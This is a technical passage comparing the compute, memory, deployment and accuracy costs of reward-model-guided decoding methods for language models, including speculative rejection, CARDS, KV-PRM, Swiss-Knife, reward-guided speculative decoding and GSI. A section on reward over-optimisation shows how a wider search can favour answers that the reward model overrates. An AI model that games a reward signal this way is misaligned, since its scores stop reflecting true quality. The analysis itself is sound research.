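The RAD paper uses GPT-2 Small, which has 85 million such weights, as the reward model in all its experiments. At k = 20, this adds 3.4 billion operations per token. GPT-2 Large needs 1.42 billion by itself, so RAD multiplies the total by 3.4. LLaMA 65B needs 129 billion, so RAD multiplies its total by only 1.03. By the same formula, a reward model as large as its target would multiply the operations by 21.

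The 3% overhead came with weaker steering. Deng and Raffel generated 25 continuations for each prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. With k = 20 and β = 0.01, RAD reduced this share from 25.7% to 0.5% on GPT-2 Large, but only from 21.5% to 8.1% on LLaMA 65B. They suspect that a vocabulary mismatch weakened the steering, since the reward model, GPT-2 Small, shares its tokenization with GPT-2 Large but not with LLaMA. They recommend a small reward model from the target's own family. The tasks were also narrow. A reward model this small can learn to detect toxicity or positive sentiment, but the papers discussed so far on general preferences mostly use reward models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

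Caching also uses memory, because the reward model must hold a branch for each of the k candidates. Deng and Raffel note that tracking and copying these branches lowers the number of tokens generated per second.

### Fewer candidates and fewer calls

Best-of-N needs little hardware in the example because ten answers fit easily on one chip. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) say that practical values of N range from 4 to 128, but that matching the best post-training methods may take 1,000 to 60,000 answers. The KV caches for that many answers don't fit in one chip's memory, and best-of-N then needs dozens or even hundreds of chips.

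Their method, speculative rejection, starts from the observation that best-of-N leaves much of this memory empty at first. Suppose each token takes 0.1 MB of cache. Five thousand answers of 10 tokens each occupy 5 GB, but once they reach 128 tokens they occupy 64 GB. Speculative rejection uses the empty space as follows:

1. The target model starts many more answers than the chip could hold at full length.
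2. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished answers.
3. The system discards a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores, and continues the rest.
4. These rounds repeat until every surviving answer is complete, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Despite its name, speculative rejection has no draft model. It relies on the score of a partial answer to roughly predict the score of the complete one. In one example, a prompt asked how to steal money from a bank account. A refusal scored 2.92 when partly written and 8.19 when complete, while an answer that began to explain the theft scored −1.88 and then −0.50. The refusal had the highest final score of 1,000 answers. Stopping every answer whose partial score was below 2.92 would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. That threshold can't be known in advance, so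 the actual method discards a fixed fraction of answers instead.

On AlpacaFarm, a set of test instructions, Sun and colleagues report that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached on one, in similar time. The ratio is so large partly because best-of-N improves slowly as N grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 answers is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above it. Best-of-N therefore needs many more GPUs to match a slightly higher reward. Speculative rejection calls the reward model several times per answer, while best-of-N calls it once, so its saving comes entirely from generation.

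Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, describe the waste on both sides. Best-of-N spends too much of the target model's work on answers it discards, while scoring at every token calls the reward model too often. Their method, CARDS, works on segments of a few words to at most about 32 tokens. It ends a segment when the target model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where a new phrase begins. The reward model then scores the whole text so far, and the system accepts the segment with probability

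min(1, exp((r − τ)/β))

where r is the score and τ is a threshold that rises as the answer grows. A segment that reaches the threshold always passes. At β = 0.5, one that falls short by 1 passes 14% of the time. After a rejection, the target model writes another segment from the same point. Because the rule treats all segments above the threshold alike, however high they score, CARDS only approximates the tilted distribution.

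Suppose CARDS writes the 128-token answer in eight segments of 16 tokens and needs two attempts at each. The target model processes 456 tokens, compared with 1,480 in best-of-10. The reward model makes 16 calls and, without a cache, reads 4,352 tokens, compared with 338,560 for scoring at every token. On the example chip, this would take about 2.3 seconds, which is much faster than scoring every token without a cache but nearly twice as long as best-of-10, because CARDS writes its attempts one after another. Li, Wang and colleagues report that CARDS takes about 70% less decoding time than existing decoding-time methods, and that GPT-4 and Claude 3 rated its answers better or tied in over 90% of comparisons.

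*TreeBoN* (2024) combines best-of-N with a tree search. The target model writes several opening segments, TreeBoN keeps the most promising ones, and the target model branches new continuations from each. Branches from the same parent can share its KV cache. TreeBoN scores segments using the token probabilities of a preference-trained language model instead of an ordinary reward model, which Li, Wang and colleagues criticise as adding computation.

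The two papers report conflicting results on whether an ordinary reward model can reliably score a fragment. Li, Wang and colleagues found that partial scores correlated strongly with final scores when segments ended at natural breaks. *TreeBoN* tested fragments one-third the length of answers longer than 128 tokens and found little correlation, even when the fragments were semantically complete. Differences in the reward models and answer lengths may explain the conflict. Pruning saves computation, but it discards good answers when the partial scores are unreliable. Speculative rejection should tolerate such errors better than a search that keeps only a few branches, because it starts with a very large pool and needs only one strong answer to survive.

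### Measured shares of GPU time

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, measured how much of best-of-N's GPU time goes to generation and how much to scoring. Three target models running on A100 chips wrote solutions to 500 mathematics problems, and reward models scored the solutions.

| Target model | Scoring time relative to generation time | Scoring as a share of the total |
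|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 101% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 10% |

These percentages come from the stated totals of 200.9%, 171.1% and 111.1%. The paper's row for the reward models alone lists 33.5%, 29.4% and 9.1%, but adding these to the 100% for generation doesn't give those totals. The totals agree with the ratios that Yuan and colleagues quote elsewhere. They also fit the paper's scorer, which runs two language models for each answer and takes twice the time listed in the table.

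A replacement that scored answers using no GPU time would therefore save at most half of the total GPU time with the smallest target model and a tenth with the largest. The rest is spent generating the candidates. The measured scoring shares may be too high, because generation ran on vLLM, which is designed for fast serving, while scoring ran on Hugging Face Accelerate, a general-purpose library.

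*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent measurement for token-by-token scoring. An ARGS response took 14.05 seconds on average, which is 110 milliseconds per token at 128 tokens. The paper includes this time to show that its own step, rescaling rewards before using them to guide decoding, adds little, about 0.03 seconds for a 128-token answer. The target and reward models both had about 8 billion weights, as in the worked example, and the ARGS time is closer to that example's 19 seconds without a cache than to its 2.1 seconds with one. The comparison is loose because hardware, software and the number of candidates all affect the time, and the average includes generation as well as scoring.

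Wang and colleagues also tried a scorer for Controlled Decoding that avoids most of the computation by reusing the target model's internal states. It is a small network that reads the target's last layer. With Qwen3-8B as the target, it raised average reward from 2.76 to 3.09 on one dataset, compared with 3.23 for ARGS. With Llama3-8B, it did not improve on unguided decoding on either dataset. The last layer may not always hold enough of the relevant information.

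### Scoring from the target model's own cache

Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KV-PRM*, give the scorer access to every layer. KV-PRM is a process reward model that reads the KV cache which the target model has already filled while writing. It was designed for multi-agent systems, in which copies of a language model take different roles, such as planner, solver and verifier, and pass long texts to one another. Scoring works in four steps:

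1. The target model finishes a step as usual, which leaves keys and values for the whole text in its cache.
2. The system appends a single token, a question mark, and switches on a LoRA adapter for that token only.
3. The token attends to the entire cache, and the model computes how likely a plus sign or a minus sign is to come next.
4. The probability of the plus sign, relative to the minus sign, becomes the score.

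KV-PRM avoids the separate pass and cache that a LoRA reward model usually needs, because its adapter is trained to use the cache that the target model produces with the adapter turned off. The training labels come from a tree search that tries many continuations and estimates how often each step leads to a correct solution.

To read L tokens, a network with hidden size d performs a number of operations proportional to dL² for attention and d²L for the other layers. To read one token that attends to L cached tokens, it needs operations proportional to dL and d². Both terms are smaller by a factor of L, so Kuang and colleagues calculate 5,000 times fewer operations for a text of 5,000 tokens. The relative amounts of computation in their results follow from this formula and the lengths of the texts.

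Measured scoring time fell by a factor of only 37, although the number of operations fell by a factor of 4,096. With an 8-billion-weight model and 4,096 tokens, a scoring call took 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 172 for a model that reads the text. Most of the 4.6 milliseconds probably went into moving weights from memory, since fetching 16 GB in that time already requires 3.5 TB per second. The extra memory per text fell by a factor of up to 34. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to the large attention maps stored during a full reading, but common attention software avoids storing them, so the saving may depend on how the comparison model was implemented.

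The text-reading models in these comparisons process the text from the first token at every call. A text scorer could instead keep its cache between steps, as RAD does, and process only the new tokens. Kuang and colleagues did not test this, but their timings allow an estimate. Suppose a 4,096-token solution has four equal steps and the system scores it after each one.

| Scorer | Tokens processed over four calls | Estimated time |
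|---|---|---|
| Text, read again at every call | 10,240 | 430 ms |
| Text, with its own cache | 4,096 | 172 ms |
| KV-PRM | 4 | 18 ms |

If reading time grows in proportion to length, as the estimate assumes, KV-PRM's advantage in time falls from a factor of 23 to 9. Shorter steps reduce it further. If each step adds 50 tokens, the cached text scorer needs about 50 times as many operations as KV-PRM, but a pass over 50 tokens takes hardly longer than a pass over one, because both spend most of their time fetching the weights. If a system scores every token, both scorers process one new token per call, so KV-PRM no longer saves operations either. It would still save memory, since a text scorer must store a second cache that grows with the text.

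KV-PRM still gives its full saving when scoring happens only once, at the end, because a text scorer then has no earlier cache to reuse. In the best-of-10 example, KV-PRM would replace 3,280 reward-model tokens with 10. A single user would wait about 1.0 seconds instead of 1.2, and a busy server would do 69% less work.

The accuracy results support the claim that KV-PRM matches text scorers, but give little support to the stronger claim that it beats them. With Qwen3-8B on the MATH benchmark, a tree search reached 69.6% with KV-PRM and 68.9% with a text scorer of the same size, while a single attempt without any scorer reached 56.7%. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, the text scorer reached 95.2% and KV-PRM 94.6%. KV-PRM had the higher average in most of the search settings, but those averages give AIME the same weight as the other benchmarks. AIME is a competition with 30 problems a year, so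 one more solved problem adds 3.3 points to its score.

Kuang and colleagues also tested a scorer that uses only the target's last layer and requires nearly the same amount of computation as KV-PRM. Its average accuracy was lower than KV-PRM's in all nine settings, by up to 3.8 points. In the setting with the largest gap, it was only about 1 point lower on MATH and on GSM8K, and the rest of the gap came from the few AIME problems. The other layers seem to help, but less than the averages suggest.

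The cache's advantage for KV-PRM is that the target model has already processed the text. The paper also explains KV-PRM's accuracy partly by a proof that the cache contains more information than the text. That argument is weak for ordinary generation, because anyone with the same weights could recompute the cache from the text. The two therefore carry the same information about whether a solution is correct.

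KV-PRM also needs access to that cache, so it suits companies that run a model themselves, not customers who reach one through an interface. The scorer and target must share an architecture. Kuang and colleagues built a converter between model families, but it lowered average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.6 points when the scores guided a search. They tested KV-PRM only on the correctness of mathematics and code, so it remains unknown whether scoring with a single added token would be as reliable for helpfulness or harmlessness.

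## The deployment work a reward model adds

Adding a reward model to the generation loop gives engineers a second model to load, feed, schedule, test and keep running, even if each scoring call takes little compute. Research set-ups show only part of this work. They run fixed benchmarks with no user waiting, and engineers can rerun them after a crash, so they are better evidence on memory, speed and quality than on reliability in a live service.

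### Memory for two models

A target model and a reward model with 8 billion weights each take about 32 GB together at 16 bits per weight. The reward model also leaves less room for KV caches, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once. Suppose a chip has 80 GB of memory and each model's cache takes 0.13 MB per token. A 2,000-token conversation then takes 0.26 GB of cache per model.

| Models on the chip | Memory left for caches | Cache per conversation | Conversations at once |
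|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 64 GB | 0.26 GB | 246 |
| Target, and a reward model that rereads the text at every call | 48 GB | 0.26 GB | 184 |
| Target, and a reward model with its own cache | 48 GB | 0.52 GB | 92 |

Keeping a cache for the reward model makes frequent scoring practical, but in this example it halves the number of users each chip can serve. These figures leave out working memory, so the actual number of users per chip would be lower.

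Smaller cards run out of memory sooner. In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) guided diffusion language models, which start from an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in the positions in any order. Their method uses the reward model's gradient to estimate how the score would change if a different token stood at each position. They timed it on a 24 GB Nvidia A5000, using targets with 7 and 8 billion weights and a reward model with 1.7 billion. At 16 bits per weight, the target and reward model together take 17 to 19 GB. A reward model with 8 billion weights would raise the total to at least 30 GB, before counting the extra memory that gradients need.

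A system that searches through many partial answers also needs a rule for which KV caches to keep. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, ran a 7-billion-parameter process reward model alongside target models of up to the same size. Their search can return to partial solutions it passed over earlier. It stores these as text with their scores, keeps KV caches only for the newest ones, and recomputes the cache when it returns to an older one.

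With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the target and eight new partial solutions per round, one version of this search averaged 54.7% on four mathematics benchmarks and generated about 16,300 tokens per problem. Beam search, which drops everything outside its current set, averaged 52.1% with 32 new partial solutions per round and generated about 35,300 tokens. These counts exclude the text the reward model processed and the recomputed caches. Tran and colleagues also plotted running time on one benchmark, MATH500, where their method kept its advantage.

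### Two vocabularies and two templates

Models from different families split text into different tokens, so the system has to turn the target's tokens back into text and tokenise it again for the reward model. This is simple for a finished answer, but the last tokens of an unfinished one can change as the target adds text. If a fragment ends in "key" and the target then adds "board", the reward model's tokeniser may replace the token for "key" with a single token for "keyboard". The system then has to remove the old token's entry from the reward model's cache and process the new token.

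Chat models also use conversation templates, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The system has to rebuild the conversation in the reward model's template and decide whether to put an end marker after an unfinished answer. Adding the marker makes the fragment look like a finished answer that stops mid-sentence, but if it is left out, a reward model trained to give its score at the marker has to give it at an unfamiliar position. Either choice can shift the scores without causing an error message.

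Gradient methods need the models' vocabularies to match more closely, because the reward model can only compare tokens in its own vocabulary. LLaDA-8B, one of the target models in the FastGuide experiments, has a different vocabulary from the reward model. Following earlier work, Thaker and colleagues represented every token that the two don't share by a vector of zeros, which gives the reward model no information about the token. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, they generated four answers per prompt and recorded the highest reward. Guidance raised the average of these highest rewards from 2.65 to 3.23. As with ARGS, however, the reward model that measured this gain had also guided the text. A separate judge's average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.08 out of 5, with a standard error of 0.03, so the true improvement may have been small.

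### Scheduling, streaming and failures

By 2025, the open-source serving engines vLLM and SGLang could each load a reward model, score a text and reuse the cache of a prefix that an earlier request had processed. The engineer still has to write the loop that connects the reward model to the target model.

If the loop fetches a score inside one of the engine's passes, every user in the batch waits for it. The loop can instead end the request after each segment, score the text and submit the longer text as a new request. This needs no change to the engine, but it works well only if the engine keeps the target's cache between requests. If the engine runs short of memory and deletes the cache, the target has to process the whole text again.

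The two models also load a chip differently, because the target model generates tokens one at a time while the reward model processes existing text in a single pass. On the example chip, a target model with 8 billion weights takes 128 milliseconds to generate 16 tokens, while a reward model of the same size takes about 15 milliseconds to process a prompt and partial answer of 270 tokens. If the models share a chip, each reward model pass delays other users' tokens. If each model has its own chip and there is only one user, the reward model's chip is idle about 90% of the time. One reward server could serve several target servers, but the best ratio depends on the length of the answers and segments and on how often the system rejects a segment.

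Chat services usually show text as the model writes it. ARGS and RAD, which score candidate tokens at every position, can still do this because each chosen token is final, although the tokens arrive more slowly. CARDS, which accepts or rejects whole segments, has to hold back each segment until it passes, so text arrives in bursts. With two attempts per 16-token segment, the first words would appear after about 0.29 seconds. Best-of-N can't show anything until every candidate is complete, which takes at least 8 seconds for a 1,000-token answer on the example chip. Tran and colleagues' search also has to finish before showing anything, because it may abandon its current solution at any point. A service could display unscored text and withdraw it later, but the user may already have read it, which defeats the purpose if the reward model is there to stop harmful answers.

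More calls also make it more likely that at least one will fail. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 misses its deadline, independently of the others. Best-of-10 can score all its candidates in one batched call, so 0.1% of its answers involve a late call. The share is 1.6% for a method that makes 16 calls per answer and 12% for one that makes a call at each of 128 tokens.

The engineer must choose whether the service waits, returns an error or continues without the reward when the reward model is unavailable. If it continues, the unmodified target model generates the text, and nothing in the text shows this. That may be acceptable if the reward model only encourages short answers, but it is much riskier if the target model depends on the reward model to refuse dangerous requests.

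FastGuide saves time by computing the reward model's gradient once and reusing it for up to eight tokens, while updating the target's own predictions after each one. With the 7-billion-weight target on JudgeBench, this took 9.6 seconds per answer, compared with 37.3 seconds for computing the gradient afresh for every token and 10.8 seconds without guidance. The highest reward among four answers averaged 2.08 with FastGuide, 2.53 with fresh gradients and 1.52 without guidance.

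Thaker and colleagues found that reusing old gradients did little harm at positions where the target was confident, but reusing the target's own predictions lowered quality. A service might therefore be able to use old gradients to cover a short delay. This would not work for ARGS or CARDS, which get a single number for each text, because a number computed for an earlier fragment doesn't help rank the tokens or segments that come after it.

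### Settings that fit only one pair of models

Reward scores have an arbitrary zero point, and their spread depends on the reward model and its training. A threshold that works for one reward model may therefore be useless for another.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* tests a form of rejection sampling that applies the CARDS acceptance rule to complete answers, with a fixed threshold. The experiments set β to 0.7 throughout, but they used a threshold of 12.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and 3.0 for a 3-billion-parameter model called GRM. If an engineer replaced Skywork with GRM and left the threshold at 12.0, an answer that scored 3.0 would pass about once in 400,000 attempts. Replacing GRM with Skywork and leaving the threshold at 3.0 would let through answers far below the intended standard.

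Changing the target model can also make a reward model less suitable. According to Tran and colleagues, a process reward model may give a partial solution a high score because the model that produced the training labels could finish it. A weaker target may be unable to finish it. The score can also be too low for a solution the target would complete correctly.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, propose refitting the settings on a small set of examples with known correct answers. They extend the tilted distribution to

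π(y|x) ∝ π_target(y|x)^α · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The exponent α controls how heavily the system relies on the target's probabilities. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary tilt, while a higher α favours answers to which the target already assigns high probability. The fitting procedure adjusts α and the reward's weight, 1/β, to make correct answers more probable. It can make the weight negative, in which case a higher reward makes an answer less probable.

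The test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads text and images, as the target. An artificial scorer picked the wrong answer at a controlled rate. The target alone was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answer. Following the scorer alone gives the scorer's accuracy, so a scorer that is right half the time would lower accuracy to 50%.

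After Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 examples, the combination did at least about as well as the target alone on the other 4,041. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, which is roughly chance on these questions, the procedure gave it a negative weight and gained accuracy by treating its choice as probably wrong. The 200 examples are easy to obtain when software can check the answers, but people have to label examples that involve preferences about tone or harm.

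In a second experiment, four small language models scored solutions to school mathematics problems by average log-probability per token. The best weights for these scores depended heavily on which model had written the solutions. The weight on Gemma-3-1B's score was −9.44 when Qwen2-1.5B wrote them and 4.65 when Phi-3.5-mini did. These scorers are ordinary language models, but the same caution applies when a company reuses a reward model with a different target model.

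Engineers need to record the target model, the reward model, both tokenisers, both templates and all the fitted settings as one version. If any of these changes, they have to test the combination again, because testing the two models separately would miss a threshold that is wrong for the pair.

### When more search lowers quality

Searching through more candidates is more likely to turn up good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. The average score can therefore keep rising after true quality has begun to fall, a problem called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

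Suppose 30% of a target's answers are correct, 69% are wrong and get lower reward-model scores than the correct ones, and 1% are wrong but get the highest scores. Best-of-N returns a correct answer when the candidates include at least one correct answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

| Candidates, N | Chance that an overrated answer is present | Chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer |
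|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 8 | 8% | 87% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 48 | 38% | 62% |

The expected reward rises throughout, so a team that monitors only the reward would see steady improvement between N = 8 and N = 48.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* reports the same pattern on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target and the Skywork model as the scorer. As N went from 2 to 48, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Best-of-N still outperformed the target alone in the main test of 210 questions, where it answered 52.5% correctly with 64 candidates, compared with 44.1% for the target.

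The results were less favourable with the smaller pair, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and GRM. ARGS lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 37.3%, although it had raised it from 44.1% to 51.4% with the larger pair. The 2.2-point drop is only about five questions, but it suggests that a decoding method can help one pair of models and harm another.

The paper's own method, GGRO, searches less widely. When the target model is uncertain about the next token, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token that should steer the answer towards a higher score. The target model continues from that token, and the system keeps the highest-scoring of at most eight versions of the segment. GGRO reached 54.0% in the main test, and its accuracy kept rising from one version to eight. The paper attributes this to comparing only a few candidates, which exposes the search to fewer extreme errors in the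 reward. However, GGRO adds to the deployment work because it needs gradients, which an endpoint that returns only scores can't supply.

### What a separate scorer makes easier

Keeping the preference outside the target model's weights has benefits besides avoiding retraining. A company can test the scorer on pairs of answers where people agree which is better, and it can log the scores behind each choice for later review. A scorer that reads plain text can also work with several target models if the company tunes the settings for each one.

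Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, designed a system around scorers that a developer can exchange while it runs. The scorers are LoRA adapters on a frozen Qwen2.5-7B model, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system writes an answer in steps:

1. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes seven candidates for the next step.
2. The 7-billion-weight model processes each candidate with each adapter on and with the adapters off. An adapter's score reflects how much it raises the log-probability of the text, averaged over its tokens.
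3. The system rescales each adapter's seven scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then adds them using the weights that the developer has chosen.
4. It compares candidates in pairs, also taking into account how likely the smaller model found them, and converts the results into ratings. It then draws the next step at random, with better odds for candidates that have high ratings and high scores.

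Swapping an adapter takes 0.05 milliseconds, and changing the weights adds no overhead. The adapters add little memory, but the system still has to store two complete language models.

The rescaling in step 3 matters because the adapters' scores have different spreads. Within a batch of candidates, the typical standard deviation was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights and no rescaling, the honesty adapter would have had about 9% of the influence instead of a third. When Karmakar and colleagues turned the rescaling off, the overall result fell by 0.217 on a scale from 0 to 1.

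The Swiss-Knife evaluation covered seven settings of the weights, with 120 prompts for each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rated the answers for quality, safety and honesty, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of those ratings. Swiss-Knife scored 0.797, compared with 0.750 for the frozen 7-billion-parameter model alone and 0.742 for best-of-N. Most of the gain came from quality, which rose from 0.696 to 0.800, while safety fell from 0.975 to 0.964.

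However, the 3-billion-weight model generates all of Swiss-Knife's text, and the comparison does not include that model on its own. Some of the gain over the frozen model may therefore come from generating text with a different model rather than from better selection.

The pairwise comparisons may offer some protection against over-optimisation. A tiny error can reverse the choice between two nearly tied candidates if a system always takes the top score. Karmakar and colleagues prove that if the system instead uses their comparison rule and draws a candidate at random based on the ratings, a small error can change the selection probabilities only by a proportionally small amount. On 125 prompts about harmlessness, average judged toxicity was 0.047 with this rule and 0.089 with a version that gave each pairing an outright winner.

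The rule also gives less weight to scores with high estimated uncertainty. But randomly swapping these estimates between candidates made no clear difference, so they probably didn't identify which scores were wrong.

Fast switching is useful only if the new settings change the answers. Across the seven settings, Swiss-Knife's overall result varied by 0.028, about as much as the 0.030 for the frozen model, which does not use the objective weights. Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty rating of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 from two mixed settings. The correlation between an objective's weight and its rating was 0.21, which was not statistically significant with only seven settings.

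Generation is also slow. Swiss-Knife generates 2.13 tokens per second with three adapters and 4.83 with one, compared with 24.5 for the frozen model. With three adapters, a 128-token answer takes about 60 seconds instead of 5. Karmakar and colleagues recommend the system when speed is not the main constraint and objectives change faster than a team can fine-tune a model. The adapters work only with the model they were trained on, so a team that replaces the 7-billion-parameter model has to retrain all three.

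## Draft-model methods that still call a reward model

An ordinary draft model speeds up generation but doesn't provide a reward, so a system that aims to sample from the tilted distribution still needs another source for the reward r. The methods below get r from a process reward model and use the draft model only to reduce how many tokens the target model generates. Most of them solve math and science problems one reasoning step at a time, with a step usually ending at a blank line.

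### Reward-guided speculative decoding

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, introduced RSD, which replaces the target model's check with a reward model's score:

1. The draft model writes the next reasoning step.
2. The process reward model reads the problem and the solution so far and gives the new step a score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is at least 0.7, the system keeps the step.
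4. If the score is lower, the system discards the step and the target model writes a new one, which the system keeps without scoring it.
5. The process repeats until the solution is complete.

Accepting a step doesn't depend on the target model's probabilities, so the target never runs on a problem where every draft step passes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter draft and a 7-billion-parameter target, the draft completed 48% of the MATH500 problems by itself, including 84% of the easiest and 19% of the hardest. The threshold controls how the work is split between the two models, and *Arbitrage* (2025), a later paper on speculative reasoning, describes it as the setting that trades efficiency against accuracy.

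With those two Qwen2.5-Math models and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 66.1%, compared with 65.3% for the target model alone. With a 7-billion-parameter draft model and a 72-billion-parameter target, the averages were 72.7% and 71.8%, respectively. On MATH500, the larger set-up solved 88.0% of problems, compared with 85.6% for the target alone, and used nearly 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations.

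The reward model limits that saving. Liao and colleagues count two operations per weight for each token, so the draft and reward models, with 7 billion weights each, together need 14/72 as many operations per token as the 72-billion-weight target. Even if the target never ran, the saving could not exceed a factor of 5.1, compared with 10.3 without the reward model.

The accuracy gains are less consistent than the savings in computation. With general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, RSD averaged 61.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model and 59.4% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 59.9% for the target model alone. The reward model still contributes something, since accepting draft steps at random, with similar computation, gave lower accuracy than any of the rules that used its score.

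Liao and colleagues prove that if the target model's steps have an average reward at least as high as the draft model's, then RSD's average reward is also at least as high as the draft model's. This does not guarantee that RSD improves on the draft model. Suppose every draft step scores 0.75 and the target model's steps average 0.95. RSD accepts every draft step, so its average is also 0.75.

The comparison with the target follows from the way RSD mixes the two models. If a is the probability that a draft step passes, then

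RSD's average reward − target's average reward = a × (average reward of accepted draft steps − target's average reward)

RSD therefore matches or beats the target at a given step only if the accepted draft steps score at least as well as the target's steps do on average. Setting the threshold at or above the target's average would ensure this, but the system would then reject more drafts and save less computation. These comparisons use the reward model's score, which can be high even when a step is wrong.

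Liao and colleagues also tried merging the reward model's weights with those of another model, which leaves one fewer model in memory. Merging it with the target raised average accuracy from 66.1% to 66.7%, but this changes the target's weights, so the target is no longer frozen. Merging a smaller reward model with the draft lowered average accuracy from 65.9% to 65.0%.

### Correcting the reward for the draft model

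Geuter and colleagues presented Guided Speculative Inference (GSI) at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Unlike RSD, GSI aims to sample from the tilted distribution. That distribution reweights text from the target model, but GSI's candidates come from the draft model, so reweighting them by exp(r/β) alone would produce a tilted version of the draft model's distribution.

The solution is to multiply and divide by the draft's probability. Let x be the problem together with the steps so far, and y a possible next step:

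π*(y|x) ∝ π_target(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

= π_draft(y|x) · (π_target(y|x)/π_draft(y|x)) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

= π_draft(y|x) exp(r̃(x, y)/β)

where the corrected reward is

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + β log(π_target(y|x)/π_draft(y|x))

Tilting the target by r therefore gives the same distribution as tilting the draft by r̃. In the earlier example, coffee had a probability of 60% under the draft and 30% under the target, so the correction halves coffee's weight. If r were the same for every step, the correction would just recover the target's distribution. The log-ratio corrects only for the difference between the two models, so the preference still has to come from r.

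GSI generates each step as follows:

1. The draft model writes n candidate steps, and the system records the probability it gave each one.
2. The target model reads the candidates in one batched pass, which gives its probability for each of them.
3. The process reward model scores the candidates, and the system computes r̃ for each.
4. The system draws one candidate, with probability proportional to exp(r̃/β).
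5. If the drawn candidate has r̃ of at least u, the system keeps it.
6. Otherwise the target model writes n new candidates, the reward model scores them, and the system draws one with probability proportional to exp(r/β).

The experiments used u = 0.5 and β = 0.05 (20 in the paper's notation). At these settings, a step with a reward of 0.9 fails the threshold if its probability under the target is less than about 1/3,000 of its probability under the draft. The log-ratio adds up over all the tokens in the step, so small differences per token can reach this limit. A 40-token step reaches it when the target's probabilities are on average 18% lower per token than the draft's, and for an 80-token step 10% is enough.

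The correction can catch errors that the reward model misses. In one MATH500 problem, the draft rounded 233/43, which is about 5.42, to 5.5. The reward model scored this step 0.998, so RSD accepted it and reached a wrong answer. The corrected reward was 0.148, which means that the step was about 24 million times less likely under the target than under the draft. GSI rejected it, and the target generated a correct replacement. The correction sometimes rejects correct steps too, because the target may word them differently.

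### How many candidates the theory requires

The derivation works only if the draft can generate every step the target can. Geuter and colleagues call this a coverage assumption and require the ratio π_target/π_draft to have a finite upper limit. The assumption usually holds when the models sample from their full vocabularies and steps have a maximum length, since every token then has some probability. But a finite ratio can still be very large, and a draft that generates the right step once in a billion attempts will almost never produce it among 16 candidates.

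Theorem 1 measures the mismatch by the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ_y π_target(y|x)²/π_draft(y|x) − 1

This is zero when the two models agree and 0.38 in the coffee example. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the theorem states that the KL divergence from π* to GSI's distribution is at most ε when

n ≥ ((χ² + 1) exp(2r_max/β) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

For χ² = 2, r_max = 1, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound gives about 201 candidates per step. The experiments used β = 0.05, which makes exp(2/β) equal to e⁴⁰ and raises the number of candidates to nearly 7 × 10¹⁸. Geuter and colleagues advise against using the bound to choose settings.

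The bound is large because it covers problems where almost every step scores zero. Where the bound has exp(2r_max/β), an earlier line of the proof has that term divided by the square of E[exp(r/β)], the average tilt factor over the target's steps. If half the target's steps score close to 1, this quotient is at most about 4, and roughly 105 candidates are enough. GSI should therefore approximate the tilted distribution well on steps the target usually gets right, but poorly on steps where good continuations are rare.

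Geuter and colleagues estimated χ² by sampling 64 draft steps at each point of 50 solutions. The estimates averaged 1.48 for one pair of models and 3.91 for the other, with maxima of 109 and 155. They may be too low, because a sample of 64 draft steps will usually miss the steps with the largest probability ratios, which are likely under the target model but very unlikely under the draft model.

Theorem 1 also covers only the first four steps of the procedure, without the threshold, and applies to one reasoning step at a time. A second theorem includes the threshold and shows that, under further assumptions about which reasoning steps pass it, the expected loss in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Neither theorem shows that a complete solution follows the tilted distribution over complete solutions. That would require the scores to measure how much each reasoning step changes the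 value function V.

### What GSI gains in accuracy and time

Geuter and colleagues tested two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion. Both pairs used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and each model had its own GPU. The main comparison is with soft best-of-n, in which one model writes n candidates for each step and the system draws one with probability proportional to exp(r/β).

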